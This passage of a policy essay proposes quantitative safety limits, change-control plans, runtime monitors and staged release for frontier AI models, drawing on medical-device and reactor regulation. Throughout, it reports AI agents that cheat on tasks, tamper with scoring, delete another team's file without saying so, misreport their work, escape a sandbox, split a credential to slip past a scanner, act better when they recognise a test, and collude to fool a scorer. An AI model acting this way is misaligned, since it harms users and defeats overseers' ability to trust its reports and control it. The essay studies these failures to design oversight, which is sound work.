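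OpenAI's rules for updates are just as loose. When it releases an updated model, it "may" run lighter tests to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new risk report. For models under the EU rules, it revises the report if something has "materially undermined" the grounds for accepting the risk, such as further training that changed what the model can do. Every six months, it also checks whether its most capable models need a new report. A model doesn't need one if its capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU code. OpenAI does not quantify "materially" or "similarly", so an outsider could not check either decision.

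In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended structured safety documentation, and ideally a full safety case, before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

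OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), explains that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model enters the next stage. The article also describes the most testable limit in any of these documents, which requires a central system to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has published no matching limit on how often a model may behave in a way that would lead staff to give that order.

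Bills before Congress in late 2026 would create a federal regulator to evaluate frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December, and the new regulator would probably have to set any numerical limits. OpenAI supports mandatory national rules based on capability, and has backed California bills on independent safety assessment and on standards for AI auditors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes another proposal, which would require every developer to show that its safeguards work before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI left the first threshold and the pass mark open.

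### From a cheating rate to an acceptance criterion

A regulator could start by limiting a rate that is already measured, the share of test runs in which an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, includes this rate. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. One agent, asked to free space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

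A rule that capped this rate at 5% would separate the models, but it would leave most parts of an acceptance criterion unsettled.

| Part | What the cheating test provides | What a rule would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of runs with any cheating | Separate counts for trivial and serious cheating |
| Comparator | Gray Swan's classification of each run | An agreed definition and a measured error rate for the classifier |
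| Permitted error | None | Which shortcuts are tolerable |
| Share of cases | None | A maximum rate, with reasons |
| Confidence | An interval around each rate | A confidence level and bound fixed before testing |
| Conditions of use | 25 scenarios | Evidence that the scenarios represent real work |

Applying a cap to the upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate would be enough to change some verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it would pass a 5% cap on the observed rate but fail the same cap on the upper bound. If this is a 95% interval, the test was about as informative as 140 independent runs.

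The choice of scenarios matters even more. Faisal lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports another benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Under a 15% cap, both models would pass Gray Swan's test, but Opus 5.5 would fail the other benchmark.

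In its 2026 work on statistical evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of test questions from its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs improve the estimate of the first, but only more questions can greatly improve the estimate of the second. For example, if a model never cheats in 25 randomly sampled scenarios, however often testers repeat them, it could still cheat in up to 11% of all scenarios, at 95% confidence. NIST's work helps evaluators report uncertainty, but it does not specify how much cheating a regulator should accept.

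Even a model that passes every independent test can still fail often when people use it at scale. By the formula for reactor software, 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. At ten million runs a day, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 daily failures. To support a rate below one failure a day at that volume, a developer would need about 30 million failure-free runs. If each took ten minutes and 10,000 ran at once, they would take three weeks. A large company could do this, whereas testing to an aircraft target would take half a million years. Finding 30 million independent, realistic tasks would be much harder than finding the computing time.

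### Limits by severity

The FDA's rules for glucose monitors limit large errors more strictly than small ones. A rule for agents could do the same by setting a separate limit, with its own confidence bound, for each level of harm. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the Reward Hacking in the Wild project, offers a usable scale. The project collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and used an AI classifier to sort them by severity. The limits in the table below are invented.

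| Severity | Share of reports | Limit per run | Failure-free runs needed at 95% confidence | Failures allowed in ten million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 40.7% | None | None | No limit |
| Minor: recoverable loss | 38.1% | 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| Significant: real cost to recover | 17.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| Severe: irreversible or critical harm | 3.4% | 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 10 |

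The shares cannot justify the limits, because nobody verified the reports and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a clumsy edit. But they do give an idea of how little testers can learn from a combined rate. If a model cheated in 4% of 3,000 runs and 3.4% of the cheating was severe, testers would see about four severe cases. The true rate of severe cheating could be from about 0.04% to 0.34% of runs.

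Critics can object that there is no agreed reference standard for cheating, and audits of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench have produced very different rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs, another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis's own audit found it in 37.1% of successful runs. Part of the gap comes from the different denominators. In Kouremetis's audit, models passed 41.5% of tasks but only 26.1% without cheating, so successful cheating occurred in about 15% of all runs. That is still about fifty times NIST's rate, though the audits also differed in their models and methods.

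AI tools that check for cheating can also be wrong. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI models, searches its logs with an AI tool. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to label cheating and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. AISI estimates how many cases the monitor misses using examples that people identified by hand, but that estimate excludes cheating subtle enough to fool people as well. When peralice checked runs that a grader had marked as cheating, they first suspected the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work was so plausible. They then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

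The objection is weaker for more serious harms. Reviewers may never agree on whether an agent that tuned its program to the test cases was cheating or being thorough, but they can check the logs to see whether it deleted another team's file or sent private data to an outside address. A regulator could therefore start with limits on a short list of recorded actions and leave the disputed cases to research. Where judgement is needed, people could audit a sample of the AI grader's verdicts, as Innolitics proposed for medical devices.

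Frontier AI rules need a separate limit for hostile users, because the arithmetic for random demands assumes that nobody is searching for the ones that fail. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to make models break their rules, and 157,308 attempts (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at all, on average 133 times each, whereas independent attempts at the 2.8% rate would give any attacker an even chance of success within about 25 messages. Evidently a few skilled people can find a weakness and use it repeatedly, so the average success rate is a poor measure of the risk from the worst attacker.

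A better limit for this case would state how much attack effort the model must withstand. It might require that 50 attackers with a record of success, working 40 hours each, cause no severe failure. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models. A regulator could therefore keep a private set of attacks that have worked on other models and run them on every new model as a minimum test. Passing would not show that a model could resist a new attack.

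### Pre-approved change plans

A predetermined change control plan for a frontier model might cover new safety filters, revised standing instructions to the model, or further training on specified kinds of data. Any other update would need a full evaluation. A plan with fixed pass marks would impose a duty where OpenAI uses "may" and a numerical threshold where it uses "materially".

Even small changes, such as new prompt wording, need testing. Kouremetis added instructions not to cheat to the prompts of 22 models. The strictest version cut the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the instructions increased cheating in four of the models. A developer that classed the new wording as an obvious safety improvement and skipped the test would have been wrong about those four. The study's 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, task and prompt, so they cannot show how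 much the results would vary if repeated.

Such plans are harder to write for frontier models, which have open-ended uses. Fibresolve's manufacturer could list every test that mattered because the program answers one question. Training a general model to write better code may also change how it answers a question about chest pain, and no plan can list every use that an update might affect. Even medical companies, whose products are far narrower, rarely use these plans, partly because they cannot foresee how their products will change.

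AI developers have an advantage over medical companies because most of their tests need no patients. Suppose the old and new versions both cheat in 0.8% of runs, and the plan allows the rate to rise by 0.8 percentage points. About 1,500 independent runs of each version would give the new one an 80% chance of passing at one-sided 95% confidence. If the plan had similar limits in ten unrelated areas, the chance of passing all ten would be only 11%. Raising that chance to about 80% would take about 3,400 runs of each version in every area, or 68,000 in total, which is feasible for automated tests but not for a clinical trial.

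The cost would therefore be manageable for updates to an existing model, and testing the ten areas would reveal many unintended effects. A new base model would still not count as a routine update. A plan could exclude new base models, any added ability to act (such as making payments) and any model that reached a higher capability tier. Developers would also need an emergency procedure, so that a company that discovers a dangerous fault does not have to leave it in place until 68,000 runs are complete. The company could restrict the model at once and finish the tests before lifting the restriction.

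### Comparison with a fixed earlier version

Changes that a plan doesn't cover, including new models, still need a comparator. A regulator could require the developer to keep one fully evaluated version and test each new version against it on the same tasks. The new version would fail if the upper confidence bound on its increase in harmful behaviour exceeded a set margin. As with medical software, this would limit bio-creep, the accumulation of small declines over successive versions.

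The UK has already made a comparison of this kind. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity tests of OpenAI's models, run before GPT-6 Astra's public release. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI switched off the filters that normally block such actions, so the result concerns what the model attempts, not what users would experience. It is still a clear warning that the newer model was worse in this respect, and nobody had to agree first on an acceptable absolute rate.

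A comparison of two model versions is misleading if the newer one is better at recognising tests. peralice put two versions of Claude Fable in an environment built to tempt them to cheat, then added one line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 cheated | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 cheated | 34% | 7% |
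| Apparent improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

With the line, the new version appears to have improved twice as much. This was a quick experiment in one artificial environment, and peralice calls it tentative. But if a model can also recognise a test without being told, the 23-point improvement may also be overstated, and repeating the test would not correct that.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them, and European regulators later required measurements on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI models is to test them with material from real use. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI already replays records of its staff's programming sessions to measure a model's tendencies before wider internal use. These replays can look much more like ordinary work than invented scenarios do.

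The regulator could also limit the effect of recognition by running matched tests with and without an announcement and capping the difference in cheating rates. Fable 5.1 would pass a cap of 10 points and Fable 5.2 would fail, even though Fable 5.2 cheated less in both conditions. A sensible response to a failure would therefore be to give less weight to the laboratory results and demand more evidence from monitored use, rather than to prefer the older model.

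An old version can also look safer only because it is less capable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the environment meant to isolate it from the outside world, so that it could post its results publicly. Earlier models had given up. A strict comparison would count this as a decline in safety even if the new model was no more inclined to break rules. That is the right result for a regulator, because the public is exposed to what the model does. An unsafe old version would set too low a standard, so the comparison works best alongside a fixed ceiling, as in Fibresolve's plan.

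### Runtime assurance

If tests cannot establish how a model will behave, a separate program could check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect, and block it or hold it for a person to review. Frontier developers already use parts of this method. OpenAI's monitor follows the whole course of a long session and can pause the work and alert the user. The company's 35-second stop operates below the level of researchers' own programs, so it works even if they forgot to include a stop function. If the central control system fails, research models stop producing output, as a well-designed reactor shuts down when it loses power.

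An aircraft monitor can calculate whether there is enough height left to recover, but no such calculation exists for whether a long series of file edits and network requests is leading to harm. OpenAI reports that when a scanner blocked a message because it contained a login credential, one model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled it later. Each step looked acceptable alone, though a more capable monitor might have detected what the sequence was doing. But the more closely a monitor resembles the model it checks, the more likely it is to share that model's weaknesses. A hostile user can also try to deceive the model and the monitor at once.

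Another weakness is that the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. An agent that acted every two seconds would take about 17 actions in 35 seconds and 4,500 in two and a half hours. A limit on stopping time should therefore start at the dangerous action rather than at the order.

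Designers can avoid much of the problem by restricting an agent's actions rather than judging its intentions. Ordinary code can block an agent from deleting files it did not create, contacting addresses outside an approved list or spending more than a fixed sum. In Gray Swan's example, these rules would have saved the other team's file without anyone having to decide whether the agent was cheating. The rules are also small enough to verify thoroughly. But they make the agent less useful, because an agent that has to ask before every deletion will interrupt its user many times a day, and the user may stop reading the requests.

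An AI monitor can then cover what the fixed rules miss, if someone measures its errors. OpenAI replayed sessions in which its model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. That case deserves a higher severity rating because of the damage it could have done. OpenAI also notes that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its misconduct, so each session needs several replays.

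Independence matters here as much as it did at Sizewell B. If a model attempted a severely harmful action once in 1,000 runs and the safeguards missed 1 in 100 such attempts, one attempt would succeed per 100,000 runs, or 100 a day at ten million runs a day. If the safeguards missed half of the attempts because the model had learned what escaped them, 5,000 a day would succeed. A rule should therefore require testers to measure the miss rate on actions the model chose while trying to avoid detection, as well as on a standard list.

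### Staged release with sampled review

Some failures appear only when a model is in use. During limited internal use of its long-running model, OpenAI saw misconduct that its earlier tests had missed, and it concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added safeguards and then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

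A regulator could turn this practice into a limit. The developer would release a model first to its staff, then to a small share of users and finally to everyone. At each stage, reviewers would check a random sample of runs, and the expansion would stop if the failure rate reached a limit fixed in advance. The acne-prescribing schedule works in much the same way, but the calculation is different for a frontier model because of its volume of use. If the model fails severely once in a million runs, reviewers who check 3,000 random runs every day would come across such a failure about once every 11 months on average.

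| Stage | Runs a day | Severe failures | Severe failures that reviewers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10,000 | One in 100 days | One in 333 days |
| 1% of public use | 100,000 | One in 10 days | One in 333 days |
| Full release | 10 million | Ten a day | One in 333 days |

Random review is almost useless for failures this rare. Reviewers would find many more of them by reading runs that a monitor had flagged. If the monitor flagged one run in 1,000 and caught 90% of severe failures, reviewers could read all 100 runs flagged each day during the 1% stage and would find a severe failure about every 11 days. They should also review some random runs, because that is the only way to estimate what the monitor misses.

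Agents' failures may not be independent, which is the harder problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty shared record. On that problem, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted did so again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

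This kind of correlation undermines the figure of 3,000 runs. If the 3,000 agents worked in networks of 256, they formed about 12 networks. If a cheat tends either to spread through a whole network or never to start, the evidence is closer to 12 observations than to 3,000. Twelve clean networks would rule out only a rate above about 22%. An early stage with few agents could also look safe because the agents rarely met. Faisal reports that during a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive an automatic scorer.

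Ordinary review does not prevent cheating from spreading among agents. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated when they could see a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. A reviewer who rejects bad work but leaves it in the shared record may be showing other agents how to cheat.

Developers can design the stages around this risk. They can count each network of agents as one observation, increase the number of connected agents as gradually as the number of users, and remove rejected work from shared records before other agents see it. They can also keep groups of agents apart so that a bad idea in one group cannot reach the others. Correlation has one benefit, because a fault shared by every copy of a model has to be found only once. A manufacturer must recover each glucose sensor from a bad production line, whereas an AI company can withdraw a faulty version from all its own servers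 at once. It cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so open-weight models need stronger evidence before release.

### An FDA for frontier models

A developer could adopt all five methods voluntarily, but it would then choose its own margins and decide whether it had met them. Some scholars have long wanted a public agency to make these decisions. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a specialist regulator that would classify algorithms, set standards and keep some products off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective. The main attraction is that developers would bear the burden of proof, as makers of medical devices do.

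Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that the FDA's approach transfers easily to AI because the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, risks can spread from one system to another, and many companies share responsibility for a finished product. Vaid's networks are a good example of risk that spreads. The product is hard to define because a model with a different prompt or new tools may behave like a different product.

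A regulator could reduce the problem of definition by approving a configuration, meaning a particular model with its filters, tools and permitted uses. A hospital that connected the model to its prescribing system would create a new configuration and need evidence for it, as device makers do now when they build on a rented model. This would divide the work sensibly between the model's developer and the companies that use it. It would do little about harms that have no failure rate to estimate, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A capability threshold, or a minimum for the effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguards, is more useful for those harms than an average over ordinary runs.

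Another objection is that FDA decides when a product may go on sale, and a similar check on AI models could come too late. In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release broke into another company's systems. Medicine also has an earlier control, because a company usually needs FDA's permission before it tests a high-risk experimental device on people. The safety documentation that OpenAI wants before a training run continues would serve a similar purpose, though OpenAI currently decides for itself whether the documentation is good enough.

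An agency would struggle to review frontier models as quickly as companies release them. FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, an insulin calculator. Gray Swan's list of new model reports has five models from two companies dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. An agency that reviewed each one from scratch would either delay them for months or approve them without much scrutiny. With change plans and comparisons with a fixed version, it could concentrate on the models that differed most from those it had already examined.

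Whoever runs the tests also needs to be independent, like the outside company that controlled access to the results of IDx-DR's trial. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from judging whether the 25 scenarios are fair. A regulator could publish the limits and scoring rules, keep the scenarios secret, and have them inspected by auditors who have no AI developers as clients.
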